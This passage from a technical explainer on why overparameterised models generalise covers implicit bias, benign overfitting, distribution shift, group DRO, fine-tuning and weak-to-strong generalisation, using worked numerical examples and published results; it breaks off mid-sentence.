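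Gradient descent still ends at one particular solution. Each step changes the weights by a multiple of the inputs, so w₁ always moves twice as far as w₂. Training that starts at (0, 0) can only reach multiples of (2, 1), and the only multiple that fits the data is (2, 1) itself.

This is also the *minimum-norm* solution, the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. Its sum is 5, compared with 10 for (1, 3) and 25 for (0, 5). Every other exact fit is (2, 1) plus a multiple of (1, −2), which leaves the training prediction unchanged. Because (1, −2) is at right angles to (2, 1), adding any nonzero multiple of it increases the sum of squares.

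The preference comes from the starting point as well as the algorithm. If training starts at (−1, 2), where the prediction for the training example is also 0, it ends at (1, 3). Researchers call such a preference the *implicit bias* of gradient descent because it isn't part of the training objective.

Zhang and colleagues give the same argument for linear models with many training examples. Every update is a combination of the training inputs, and only one such combination fits all the labels. Ridge regression converges to the same solution as its penalty λ shrinks to zero. In the example, it gives 5/(5 + λ) times (2, 1), which approaches (2, 1).

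However, a small norm does not guarantee good predictions. Zhang and colleagues fitted handwritten digits exactly with a minimum-norm method and got 1.2% of new digits wrong. Preprocessing the images halved the error, although the norm rose from 220 to 390.

### Where the noise goes

If the labels contain noise, an exact fit has to reproduce it. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows when the minimum-norm fit can do so with little harm to its predictions.

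A simplified, invented case shows the mechanism. The 100 training examples have label noise with variance 1. Five strong inputs each have variance 1 and a true weight of 1, and 10,000 weak inputs each have variance 0.001 and a true weight of 0.

1. The weak inputs of each example form a long random pattern with a squared length of about 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. The patterns of different examples are nearly at right angles.
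2. The model can therefore correct its prediction for one training example by adding a multiple of that example's pattern to the weak weights, which hardly changes its other predictions. Correcting an error of e adds e²/10 to the sum of squared weights.
3. The minimum-norm fit makes the squared strong weights plus all these e²/10 terms as small as possible. Multiplying by 10 and dividing by the 100 examples turns this into the average squared error of the strong inputs' predictions plus 0.1 times their squared weights. This is ridge regression with λ = 0.1.
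4. A new case has its own pattern, nearly at right angles to all 100 stored ones. The stored corrections therefore add an error of only about 100/10,000 = 0.01 to its prediction.

The strong weights keep about 91% of the signal. Their remaining noise adds about 0.04 to the error, and the lost signal adds another 0.04. The total error is about 0.09, even though the model fits every noisy label exactly.

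For more general data, Bartlett and colleagues prove that the expected error from noise of variance σ² is, up to constant factors,

σ² × (k/n + n/R)

Here n is the number of examples, k is the number of strong directions, and R is the effective number of weak ones. The strong directions are the k with the largest variances, where k is the smallest number for which the total variance of the remaining directions, divided by the largest variance among them, exceeds a constant times n. R is the square of the weak directions' total variance, divided by the sum of their squared variances, so it equals the number of weak directions when their variances are all equal.

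The error is small only if there are few strong directions and many weak ones compared with n. If the example had 200 weak inputs with the same total variance, the stored noise alone would add an error of at least about 0.5. The total variance must also be small compared with n, or the built-in ridge penalty removes too much signal.

If the list of directions is infinite and stays fixed as the sample grows, these conditions hold only when the variances fall just fast enough for their sum to be finite. Many more patterns of variance meet them if the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the sample. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends the analysis to other measures of the size of the weights, and shows that the result can depend on whether the inputs follow a normal distribution.

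### Zero and negative penalties

In the example, the weak inputs add an implicit penalty of 0.1. If an implicit penalty is already too strong, any further shrinkage makes the predictions worse, and the best explicit penalty is negative.

Raising the variance of each weak input to 0.005 brings the built-in penalty to 0.5. The model then keeps only two-thirds of the strong signal, and its error rises to about 0.6. Setting the explicit penalty λ to −0.3 reduces the overall penalty to 0.2 and the error to about 0.25, even though the stored noise adds more error than before. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) explains negative penalties as reversing shrinkage that noisy inputs have already caused. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (2024) gives a similar account, in which the induced penalty is larger than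 the explicit one.

These cases also occur in real data. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) reports that the best penalty can be zero or negative when there are many inputs and a moderate signal-to-noise ratio, and cites 2020 experiments on real data where a negative penalty was best. *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ2 Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (2020) found that a vanishing or negative penalty can also help certain two-layer neural networks. *A Ridge Too Far* (2025) notes in its review of this work that much depends on how the variances of the inputs differ and whether the signal lies in the high-variance directions.

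A best penalty of zero supports exact fitting, but a negative one does not, because a negative penalty, like a positive one, moves the model away from the training labels. In the two-weight example, putting λ = −1 into the ridge formula gives weights of (2.5, 1.25) and a prediction of 6.25 for the training example, whose label is 5. (The penalised objective has no minimum at this λ, but the formula still gives an answer.) When the best penalty is negative, departing from the exact fit still helps, but in the opposite direction to shrinkage.

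### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Bartlett and colleagues call overfitting *benign* when an exact fit to noisy data still predicts almost as well as possible. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) argue in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* that real networks usually do worse than this. They classify training methods by what happens to the error on new cases as the training sample grows without limit.

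| Type | Error as the sample grows | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Reaches the lowest possible value | Early-stopped networks; a vote among slowly increasing numbers of nearest neighbours |
| Tempered | Settles above that value but below the catastrophic level | Networks trained to an exact fit; copying the single nearest neighbour |
| Catastrophic | Grows without limit in regression, or matches random guessing in classification | Models at the double-descent peak |

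Mallinar and colleagues apply the terms to any training method, including those that do not fit the data exactly.

Nearest-neighbour methods give a simple example of the difference between benign and tempered overfitting. Suppose a random 10% of two-class training labels are wrong. A classifier that copies the label of the most similar training example fits the training set exactly, and it gets about 10% of new cases wrong however many examples it has. If the five nearest examples all share the new case's true class, a majority vote among them is wrong only when at least three of their labels are wrong, which happens about 0.9% of the time. The vote removes most of the noise because it does not have to reproduce every training label.

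Mallinar and colleagues flipped some of the labels in a two-class version of CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) and trained a large ResNet to fit them exactly. More flipped labels led to more errors on new images, and much of this increase remained as the training set grew. In a similar test on handwritten digits, a network trained to an exact fit was tempered (some of the extra error remained as the training set grew), while the same architecture trained for a single pass was benign (its error approached the lowest possible).

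This result is compatible with Bartlett and colleagues' theorem. Their benign cases mostly need more directions than examples, whereas Mallinar and colleagues keep the number of input dimensions fixed as the sample grows. For some *kernel* methods, which predict from a fixed measure of similarity to the training examples, the excess error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of input dimensions, so these methods approach benign overfitting as the dimension grows but don't reach it.

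Low label noise also helps to explain why Zhang and colleagues' unregularised networks did so well on CIFAR-10. Most of the dataset's labels are right, so an exact fit reproduces little noise. When the researchers made a share of the labels random, the networks still fitted the training data exactly, and the test error rose steadily with that share.

### Whether an unstated preference is a departure

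A network that fits every training label has the lowest possible training error, so it has not departed from the estimated objective. But the objective alone does not explain why the network generalises. Zhang and colleagues point out that a network can fit the training set exactly and still fail on new cases, for example if one also forces it to give random labels to the test data.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) adopts a distinction between *regularisation*, which gives up some fit in exchange for simplicity, and *inductive bias*, the preference that breaks ties among equally good fits. By these definitions, the (2, 1) solution in the two-weight example involves an inductive bias but no regularisation. Developers could also state the preference as a second objective, to minimise the weights among all exact fits, and gradient descent from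 zero would meet that exactly too.

The benign example is harder to classify because the model as a whole does not depart from the training objective, but the part that matters for new cases does. Its five strong weights, which do nearly all the useful predicting, are the weights that ridge regression would give. They fit the training labels less closely than they could, and the 10,000 weak weights fit what remains. Exact fitting therefore shows that a system need not give up training accuracy in some settings, but it does not show that a system can do without shrinkage.

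### Wilson's case for the older theory

Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that none of this requires a new theory. In his view, a model can be as flexible as one likes and still generalise if it has a *soft inductive bias*, a preference for some solutions that doesn't rule out the others. His example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty on each term that grows with its power. It fits simple data with a simple curve and uses the high powers only when the data require them, but it can also fit pure noise exactly.

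Wilson supports this with a relative of the PAC-Bayes bounds. Fix a way of encoding networks before seeing the data. Apart from a small correction for the code, with probability at least 1 − δ, every network that takes C bits to describe satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √[(C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

The bound depends on the length of the network's compressed description, not on the number of weights. With 50,000 training images, a network that fits them all and compresses to 8,000 bits has a true error of at most about 24%. A network that fits 50,000 random ten-class labels needs about 166,000 bits to store them, and its bound is above 100%. The bound therefore distinguishes Zhang and colleagues' two runs, which capacity cannot do. Wilson cites an actual bound of 16.6% for a network with millions of weights on CIFAR-10.

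He also argues that larger networks often compress better after training, and that good generalisation does not require the implicit bias of stochastic optimisers. For the second claim he relies on Geiping and colleagues' full-batch training and Chiang and colleagues' guess-and-check. Peleg and Hein's comparison weakens the guess-and-check evidence, because well-initialised SGD did much better than guess-and-check.

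The bound is less useful when some training labels are wrong. If 10% of two-class labels are flipped at random, a network that fits the data exactly has to encode which ones, which takes about 0.47 bits per example. Its bound then stays above 40% however large the sample. A simple network that ignores the flips has a training error of about 10%, and its bound approaches 10% with enough data. Choosing by this bound would therefore favour the simple network, although the bound does not prove that the exact fit is worse. Sterkenburg and colleagues likewise observe that Wilson's theorem belongs to a classical method that trades fit for simplicity, and ask whether it is in fact a form of regularisation.

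Their main objection is that classical theorems connect good generalisation to the simplicity of a whole class of models, while the newer explanations rely on the simplicity of an individual model, which depends on how one describes it. In the two-weight example, measuring the first input in units a tenth the size changes its training value from 2 to 20. Gradient descent with both weights starting at zero then reaches a different exact fit, which predicts about 2.5 for the new case instead of 3.

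A poor choice of encoding makes Wilson's bound loose but not false. The bound can show that a particular compressible network will generalise, but not why networks trained on real data turn out to be compressible. Wilson attributes their compressibility to a bias towards short descriptions that real data and neural networks share. Sterkenburg and colleagues regard this as a substantive assumption about the data that still needs support. They consider two possible explanations, that the world itself is simple and that the way people collect and organise data makes the data simple, but endorse neither.

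### Language models and repeated data

The evidence from exact fitting applies less directly to large language models. Wilson notes that many of them do not have more parameters than training data. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) adds that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size, possibly because early stopping and similar methods suppress it.

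The number of passes through the data also matters. If a model sees each example once, and the examples are independent draws without duplicates, its loss on each example just before training on it is a fair estimate of its loss on new cases. Each update then follows a noisy but unbiased estimate of the gradient of that loss, so the model has no fixed sample to overfit. On a second pass, the model has already adjusted to the examples, and a gap can open between training and test error. Nakkiran and colleagues showed that test error can change direction after that, but they trained on the same small set of images thousands of times.

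## Accuracy when the data change

Most of the evidence so far comes from tests on new cases from the same source as the training data. These tests cannot reveal faults such as the insect classifier's reliance on leafy backgrounds. A departure that lowers error on familiar data might have no effect on unfamiliar data, or might raise error there. Researchers ran most of the key experiments between 2019 and 2022, on image classifiers and small language models, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to current systems, although the mechanisms behind them are more general.

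### Gains that carry over

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They tested each model on held-out data from its training source and on data from a different source. They then converted each accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2, and plotted each model's two converted accuracies against each other.

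On most of the data sets, the points fell close to a straight line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10.2, a later attempt to collect the same kind of photographs, the line explained 99.7% of the variation. For 162 models that classified satellite images, tested on images from later years and scored by accuracy in the region where each did worst, it explained 98.4%. Accuracy usually dropped on the new data, but the ranking of the models hardly changed.

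Changing the penalty, the model size, the number of training steps or the number of examples moved a model along the line but not off it. The earlier findings on overfitting therefore still hold on these data sets. If stopping early raises accuracy on familiar photographs, it also raises accuracy on the new ones by a predictable amount.

Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple model. Inputs from two classes are normally distributed around μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights w then has a converted accuracy of z = w·μ/(σ‖w‖). In the new data, α multiplies μ, γ multiplies σ, and the class centres also move a distance β in a random direction Δ (in opposite directions for the two classes). The converted accuracy becomes

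z′ = (α/γ) z + β (w·Δ)/(γσ‖w‖)

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ. The second differs between classifiers, but it shrinks like 1/√d because a random direction in d dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any fixed w. With α = 0.7, γ = 1 and very large d, a classifier with 90% accuracy on familiar data gets about 81.5% on the new data, and one with 95% gets about 87.5%.

The argument holds only if Δ is unrelated to the classifier. An adversary who chooses Δ after seeing w can break the relation, and so can pretraining on other data that contain information about Δ.

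The relation also failed in some of the experiments. Models that were 95% accurate on slides of breast tissue from hospitals in the training data scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. When Miller and colleagues added random noise of equal strength in all directions to the CIFAR-10 test images, the line explained only 44% of the variation. It explained 93% when the noise had the same pattern of variance as the images.

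When inputs become noisy, a penalty can help more than its effect on familiar data suggests. In linear regression, adding independent noise of variance λ to every input raises the expected squared error by λ times the sum of the squared weights, which is exactly the ridge penalty. The ridge fit is therefore optimal for the training inputs with noise added, although it departs from the optimum for the clean inputs. Miller and colleagues report that ridge penalties are effective against such noise in a version of their model. Ordinary penalised networks also performed better on corrupted images than nearly exact Bayesian ones did. The ridge penalty works against this noise because it has the same form as the error the noise adds. If the noise affected only one input, an equal penalty on all of them would mostly remove useful signal.

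### When noisy labels reverse the relation

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) identifies conditions under which better accuracy on familiar data goes with worse accuracy on new data. Wrong training labels can cause this if the model fits them exactly and the inputs include many features irrelevant to the task. The model then stores the wrong labels in its weights on the irrelevant features, as in benign overfitting.

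An invented example shows how much damage this can do. Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of a total score, to which the relevant feature contributes +1 for one class and −1 for the other. Because it has memorised wrong labels, the classifier also gives weights of +0.05 or −0.05 to 100 irrelevant features, each of which varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1. On familiar data, these features together add random variation with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the score, so the classifier is wrong about 2.3% of the time.

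Suppose each irrelevant feature in data from a new source shifts by 0.3 in the direction opposite to its weight. Every score drops by 100 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 1.5. The classifier then misclassifies about 84% of the first class and almost none of the second, for an average error of about 42%. If the shifts had the same size but random signs, the scores would typically move by only about 0.15, and the error would stay near 3%.

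Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error that depends on these quantities. It applies when the weights on irrelevant features are not too small, the average shift opposes them, and many cases lie fairly close to the decision boundary. The bound rises as the model uses more irrelevant features. They consider the condition on the shift mild because a shift exactly at right angles to the weights is unlikely. But in Miller and colleagues' model, a random shift comes very close to a right angle when there are many dimensions. With 300 dimensions, as in Sanyal and colleagues' simulations, it is typically about 3 degrees away from a right angle. The relation in those simulations was clearly negative when the shift was within 45 degrees of directly opposing the weights, and it became positive as the angle approached 90. A reversal therefore requires the change in the data to be connected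 to what the model learned.

In an experiment on shortcuts, Sanyal and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was below five, and coloured the digits so that colour partly predicted the label. The test digits had clean labels and a weaker link between colour and label. When the training labels had little noise, networks that did better on data like the training data also did better on the test digits, but with more label noise this relationship reversed.

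The researchers then trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the geographic region partly predicted the label. They compared three groups.

- Networks that fitted clean labels exactly showed a positive relation between familiar and new accuracy.
- Networks that fitted noisy labels exactly, with a noise probability of 0.5, showed a negative one.
- Networks trained on the same noisy labels without fitting them all, because of early stopping, stronger penalties or smaller width, showed a positive but weaker one.

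In the simulations with noisy labels, larger training sets raised accuracy on familiar data but lowered it on shifted data, because they contained more wrong labels to memorise. The earlier example of benign overfitting would also lose accuracy if the data shifted. Moving its 10,000 weak inputs by one unit, about a third of their usual length, in the direction of the stored noise would raise the squared error from 0.09 to nearly 10.

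The noise probability of 0.5 is far higher than in most curated data sets, and Sanyal and colleagues found evidence that the reversal on their image data also required the built-in shortcut. Still, the comparison shows that memorised errors which barely reduce accuracy on familiar data can reduce it much more when the data change.

### Equally good fits that behave differently

A clean data set does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere either. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source. Developers then have no reason to prefer one model to another, although the models may behave very differently in use.

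One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic. Each infected person infects β others per day at first and stays infectious for D days on average. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. The rate is 0.2 per day both for β = 0.3 and D = 10 and for β = 1.2 and D = 1, so the two pairs fit the early data equally well. But the standard formula for the epidemic's peak gives about 30% of the population infected at once for the first pair and about 1.5% for the second. Gradient descent returned different pairs depending on where it started.

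Neural networks behave similarly. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers on ImageNet that differed only in their random seed. Their accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on ordinary images poorly predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones.

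The same pattern appeared in language. Networks fine-tuned to rate the similarity of sentences all had correlations with human ratings between 0.87 and 0.90. But the correlation between their association of professions with men or women and employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. In medical genomics, 1,000 linear models predicted eye pressure in British patients about equally well, but their ranking in that group hardly predicted their ranking in patients of other backgrounds.

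This is compatible with Miller and colleagues' straight lines. Their models covered a wide range of accuracies, and a line can explain nearly all of that variation while leaving differences of a few points between models with the same accuracy on familiar data. D'Amour and colleagues kept accuracy on familiar data almost constant, so they could see only those remaining differences. The size of the differences also depends on the type of change. On photographs with unusual poses and settings, the standard deviation across the 50 networks was only 0.2 points.

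When a good model and a bad one fit the training data equally well, a problem known as underspecification, departing from the training objective will not by itself select the good one. The method must also be biased towards the right kind of solution. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that such a bias need not reduce accuracy on familiar data, since the right model may already be among those that fit equally well. They recommend testing explicitly for the behaviour that an application requires.

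### Stopping adversarial training early

Developers can also put the expected change into the training objective. In *adversarial training*, an attack algorithm alters each training image slightly to make the network fail, and the network then learns from the altered image. A common limit on the alteration is 8 steps out of 255 for each colour value, which a person would barely notice. The *robust error* is the error rate on new images after such an attack.

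Networks trained on unaltered images often keep improving after they fit the training set. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that adversarially trained networks usually do not. On CIFAR-10, robust test error fell to 43.2% soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while robust training error kept falling. On ImageNet, with a smaller limit on the attack, robust test error rose from 62.7% to 85.5%.

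Rice and colleagues showed that stopping plain adversarial training early did about as well as most of the many newer methods reported to improve on it. One popular newer method, TRADES, had a published robust error of 43.4%, and it also got worse when they trained it to the end.

These figures come from using the test images to choose when to stop training, so the researchers repeated the experiment using 1,000 held-out training images to choose instead. On a smaller network, this gave a robust error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% at the best stopping point chosen with the test images.

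Other ways of limiting the fit were less effective than early stopping. When the smaller network was trained to the end, its error was 55.2% with the best penalty on squared weights and 48.8% with random patches of each image hidden. Both methods could nearly match early stopping at some point during training, but performance still declined later. Only adding 500,000 images labelled by another classifier clearly improved on early stopping alone. It reduced the error to 40.2%, but only when training was also stopped early.

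Double descent does not prevent longer training from raising robust error. Wider networks had lower robust error both at their best point in training and at the end, but the error rose after the best point at every width. Rice and colleagues say that neither classical statistics nor the newer theory fully explains this pattern.

The training and test attacks are of the same kind, so this is ordinary overfitting of an unusual objective. This section includes it because the objective incorporates the change in the data that developers expect. Early stopping reduced the error because the held-out images were attacked too, so accuracy on them reflected performance under attack.

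### Training for the worst group

The training data may already include a few examples of the new conditions. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. The task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appeared on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A network that relies on the background does well on average but badly on those 56.

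They compared ordinary training, which minimises the average loss, with *group DRO* (distributionally robust optimisation), which minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss. Group DRO requires group labels for the training examples, but the network does not need them to make predictions. A second task was to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs, where blond men were the smallest group.

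The table gives accuracy on new cases from the worst group.

| Training | Birds, average loss | Birds, group DRO | Hair, average loss | Hair, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-exact fit | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on squared weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

When the networks fitted the training data almost exactly, group DRO made no difference on the hair task, because a network with almost zero loss in every group is nearly optimal for both objectives. Group DRO helped somewhat on the bird task, although Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly. The networks failed on the rare group because they had memorised its few examples, which does not help with new ones.

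A strong penalty or early stopping prevents the network from fitting every training example, so it has to make some mistakes. The average loss rises least when those mistakes fall in the smallest group. Misclassifying all 56 waterbirds on land lowers average accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points. Group DRO penalises those mistakes much more heavily, so the network has to learn something about the bird itself. Average accuracy remained high, at 96.6% for birds and 93.5% for hair colour with the strong penalty.

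The same departure from an exact fit therefore helped under one objective and hurt under the other. Measuring only average accuracy would not have revealed the harm, because on the hair task the strong penalty raised the ordinary network's average from 94.8% to 95.8% while its accuracy on the worst group fell.

On a third task, judging whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, early stopping raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7%. Stronger penalties did not help on this task.

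Small groups also have noisier loss estimates. With the strong penalty, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest bird group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. This makes training focus more on groups whose training loss probably understates their test loss, much as shrinkage discounts noisy estimates more heavily. Worst-group accuracy on birds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

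All of this requires developers to know which groups matter. The insect classifier's developers would need some photographs of insects away from leaves and would have to label them as a group. Group DRO cannot help if every insect in the training set sits on a leaf.

### Fine-tuning without losing useful features

Information about new conditions can also come from an earlier stage of training. Developers often start with a network *pretrained* on a large and varied data set, then adapt it to a task using a smaller data set. They can *fine-tune* all the weights or use *linear probing*, which trains only the last layer, the *head*, to turn the network's existing features into answers.

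*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared fine-tuning with linear probing on ten image data sets. Fine-tuning was more accurate on familiar data (85% against 83%) but less accurate on data from different sources (59% against 66%).

A small example, adapted from theirs with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. Suppose the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂ and the pretrained network computes the feature x₁ + x₂. The full model is v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where b₁ and b₂ start at 1 and the head v starts at 0. In the fine-tuning data, x₂ is always zero.

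1. Linear probing changes only v, which rises to 2. The model computes 2x₁ + 2x₂ and is right everywhere.
2. Fine-tuning changes v and b₁ together until their product is 2. It never changes b₂, because x₂ is always zero and the gradient for b₂ is therefore zero.
3. With very small steps, v² − b₁² keeps its starting value of −1, so training ends with v ≈ 1.25 and b₁ ≈ 1.60.
4. The fine-tuned model computes 2x₁ + 1.25x₂. It is right on all the familiar data and wrong whenever x₂ is not zero.

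Stopping early would not help. During fine-tuning v rises steadily from 0 to 1.25, so the coefficient on x₂ is closest to 2 at the end. Kumar and colleagues prove a more general version of this for two-layer linear networks. In their experiments too, fine-tuning did not match linear probing on the new data at any point in training when the pretrained features were good and the change was large.

The proposed remedy is to do linear probing first and then fine-tune. In the example, probing already gives zero training error, so fine-tuning changes nothing. In real networks, fine-tuning after probing still changes the features, but 10 to 100 times less than ordinary fine-tuning does. On average, the two-step method was about 1 percentage point more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on familiar data and 10 points more accurate on new data.

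Both methods minimise the same training loss and differ only in where the head starts, so the improvement does not require fitting the training data any less well. The starting point determines which of many good solutions training reaches, as it does when gradient descent fits a linear model exactly. Fine-tuning could still do better than probing on new data if the pretrained features were weaker, or if the new data closely resembled the old.

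*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021), by Wortsman and colleagues, takes a different approach, which works after ordinary fine-tuning. A *zero-shot* model is one that can attempt a task without any training on it. If θ₀ stands for its weights and θ₁ for the weights after fine-tuning, the method uses

(1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

for some α between 0 and 1. The original model does well when the data change and the fine-tuned one does well on familiar data. The averaged model can recover much of the accuracy on changed data that fine-tuning lost while keeping most of the gain on the task.

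A linear model illustrates why. Suppose the right weights are (1, 1), the original model's weights are (0.6, 1), and fine-tuning changes the model's weights to (1, 0.6). Familiar cases vary only in the first input, while new cases vary equally in both. The squared errors below ignore noise.

| Model | Weights | Familiar error | New error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.6, 1) | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Fine-tuned | (1, 0.6) | 0 | 0.16 |
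| Halfway | (0.8, 0.8) | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Averaging the two models halves the error on new cases because they are wrong in different directions. It shrinks the fine-tuned weights towards the original model's. Shrinking them towards zero would make both worse here. Averaging would stop helping if the original model's second weight were as wrong as the fine-tuned one.

Averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned networks works because the fine-tuned network started from the original. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* reports that accuracy stays high along the straight line between the two sets of weights. Without that shared starting point, averaging could easily produce useless outputs, because a deep network's output is not linear in its weights. If fine-tuning changes only the final linear layer, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the outputs.

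*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) extends the method to language models by averaging early and late checkpoints of a model fine-tuned on reasoning problems. Late checkpoints are more often right on a single attempt, but their answers are less varied. In tests on mathematics problems with Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, the averaged model was more likely to produce at least one right answer in several attempts. Reinforcement learning also reached a higher single-attempt accuracy with less data when it started from the averaged model than from either checkpoint. These results support the claim that fine-tuning discards something useful that averaging can recover. But the benefit here is variety in the answers, so the study does not directly test accuracy when the data change.

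### Purpose-built objectives under equal tuning

Group DRO uses groups that the developers have already seen. Methods for *domain generalisation* attempt the harder task of training on several sources, or domains, such as photographs and paintings, and then working on a new one, such as cartoons. Most add a term to the training objective that rewards whatever stays the same across the training domains, in the hope that it will also stay the same in the new one.

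Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that inconsistent tuning had made many of these methods look better than they were (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020). They built a test suite called DomainBed, with seven image data sets, eight such methods and plain error minimisation. They gave every method the same network architectures and data augmentation, and 20 random choices of settings. They repeated the study three times and trained 45,900 networks in total.

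In the DomainBed experiments, plain error minimisation averaged 67.0% accuracy on unseen domains when settings were chosen using held-out data from the training domains. The best of the other methods, CORAL, which makes the mean and covariance of the features match across domains, averaged 67.2%. Group DRO averaged 65.5%. It had helped Sagawa and colleagues because their groups included the conditions on which they tested. In DomainBed, the hardest training domain, on which group DRO concentrates, need not resemble the test domain.

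However, plain training used a larger pretrained network than most earlier work, and on the realistic data sets it also used augmentation that randomly cropped images and changed their colours. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as a way of removing features, since a network that sees the same object in many colours learns to ignore colour. This helps if colour is what changes between domains, so some information about the expected change entered through the data instead of the objective.

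Two later papers draw opposite lessons about how closely to fit the training domains. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, argue that the differences between methods mostly come from how each trades training error against model complexity. They recommend ordinary error minimisation with a penalty, and choose its strength by holding out one training domain at a time. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) argues that the special terms these methods add do harm by raising the training error. It minimises such a term only among solutions where the training error has already stopped improving. Sanyal and colleagues' results suggest that the better advice may depend on the labels, because keeping the training error as low as possible is much riskier if some labels are wrong and a shortcut is available.

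Tuning is difficult in either case, because the developers have no data from the new domain. In DomainBed, holding out whole training domains for tuning gave worse results than holding out random images, although it seems closer to the real task. The accuracy of plain error minimisation fell from 67.0% with random images to 63.8% with whole domains. Most of that drop came from one data set of coloured digits, in which the link between colour and label differs from domain to domain.

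*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), one of the special objectives, looks for features on which the same final classifier is best in every training domain. On the coloured digits, with settings chosen on the training domains, it scored 51.8%, about the same as plain training's 52.0%. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose each method's settings using data from the test domain, IRM scored 70.2% and plain training 58.5%. IRM could therefore find a better solution, but accuracy on the training domains didn't identify it. Across all seven data sets, IRM's advantage with test-domain tuning was only 0.3 points.

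A departure thus helped most under new conditions when it added information that the average training loss lacked. The attacked held-out images, the group labels and the pretrained weights all did this. Early stopping and general penalties add no such information by themselves. On many data sets they only move a model along Miller and colleagues' line, and in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments they came at the expense of accuracy on the rare group. Stopping before a network memorises wrong labels is an exception. It requires no knowledge of the new conditions because the wrong labels are already in the training data.

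## Models that improve on the flawed labels they learn from

A classifier can be more accurate than the labels it learned from. The vote among five nearest neighbours was one example, but the wrong labels there were random. Mistakes in labels from a less capable model are harder to correct, because it tends to repeat them on similar cases. In *weak-to-strong generalisation*, a strong model (the student) learns from the labels of a weaker one (the teacher) and does better than the teacher.

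The student's estimated objective is to agree with the teacher, but its intended objective is to be right. A student that always agreed with the teacher would copy every mistake, so it can only beat the teacher by departing from some of the labels. This helps if those labels are mostly wrong and does harm if they are mostly right.

### Training GPT-4 on a weaker model's labels

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this as a stand-in for the future problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They used a small language model in place of the people.

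1. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels. This was the teacher.
2. The teacher labelled new examples, and they fine-tuned a large pretrained model on those labels. This was the student.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels, to show how well it could do. They called its performance the ceiling.

They scored each student by the *performance gap recovered*:

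(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

In a side experiment on photographs, for example, the teacher's accuracy was 56.6%, the student's 64.2% and the ceiling 74.9%. The student recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between the teacher and the ceiling, or about 42%.

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest. On 22 language classification tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when teacher and student were close in size, but almost nothing with the smallest teachers. Some chess students with much weaker teachers did worse than the same model without fine-tuning.

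In the third task, reward modelling for a chatbot, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. The models date from 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

### Rewarding the student for disagreeing

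Burns and colleagues improved the language results by changing the training target. In their *confidence loss*, the target for each example is

(1 − α) × teacher's probability + α × student's own answer

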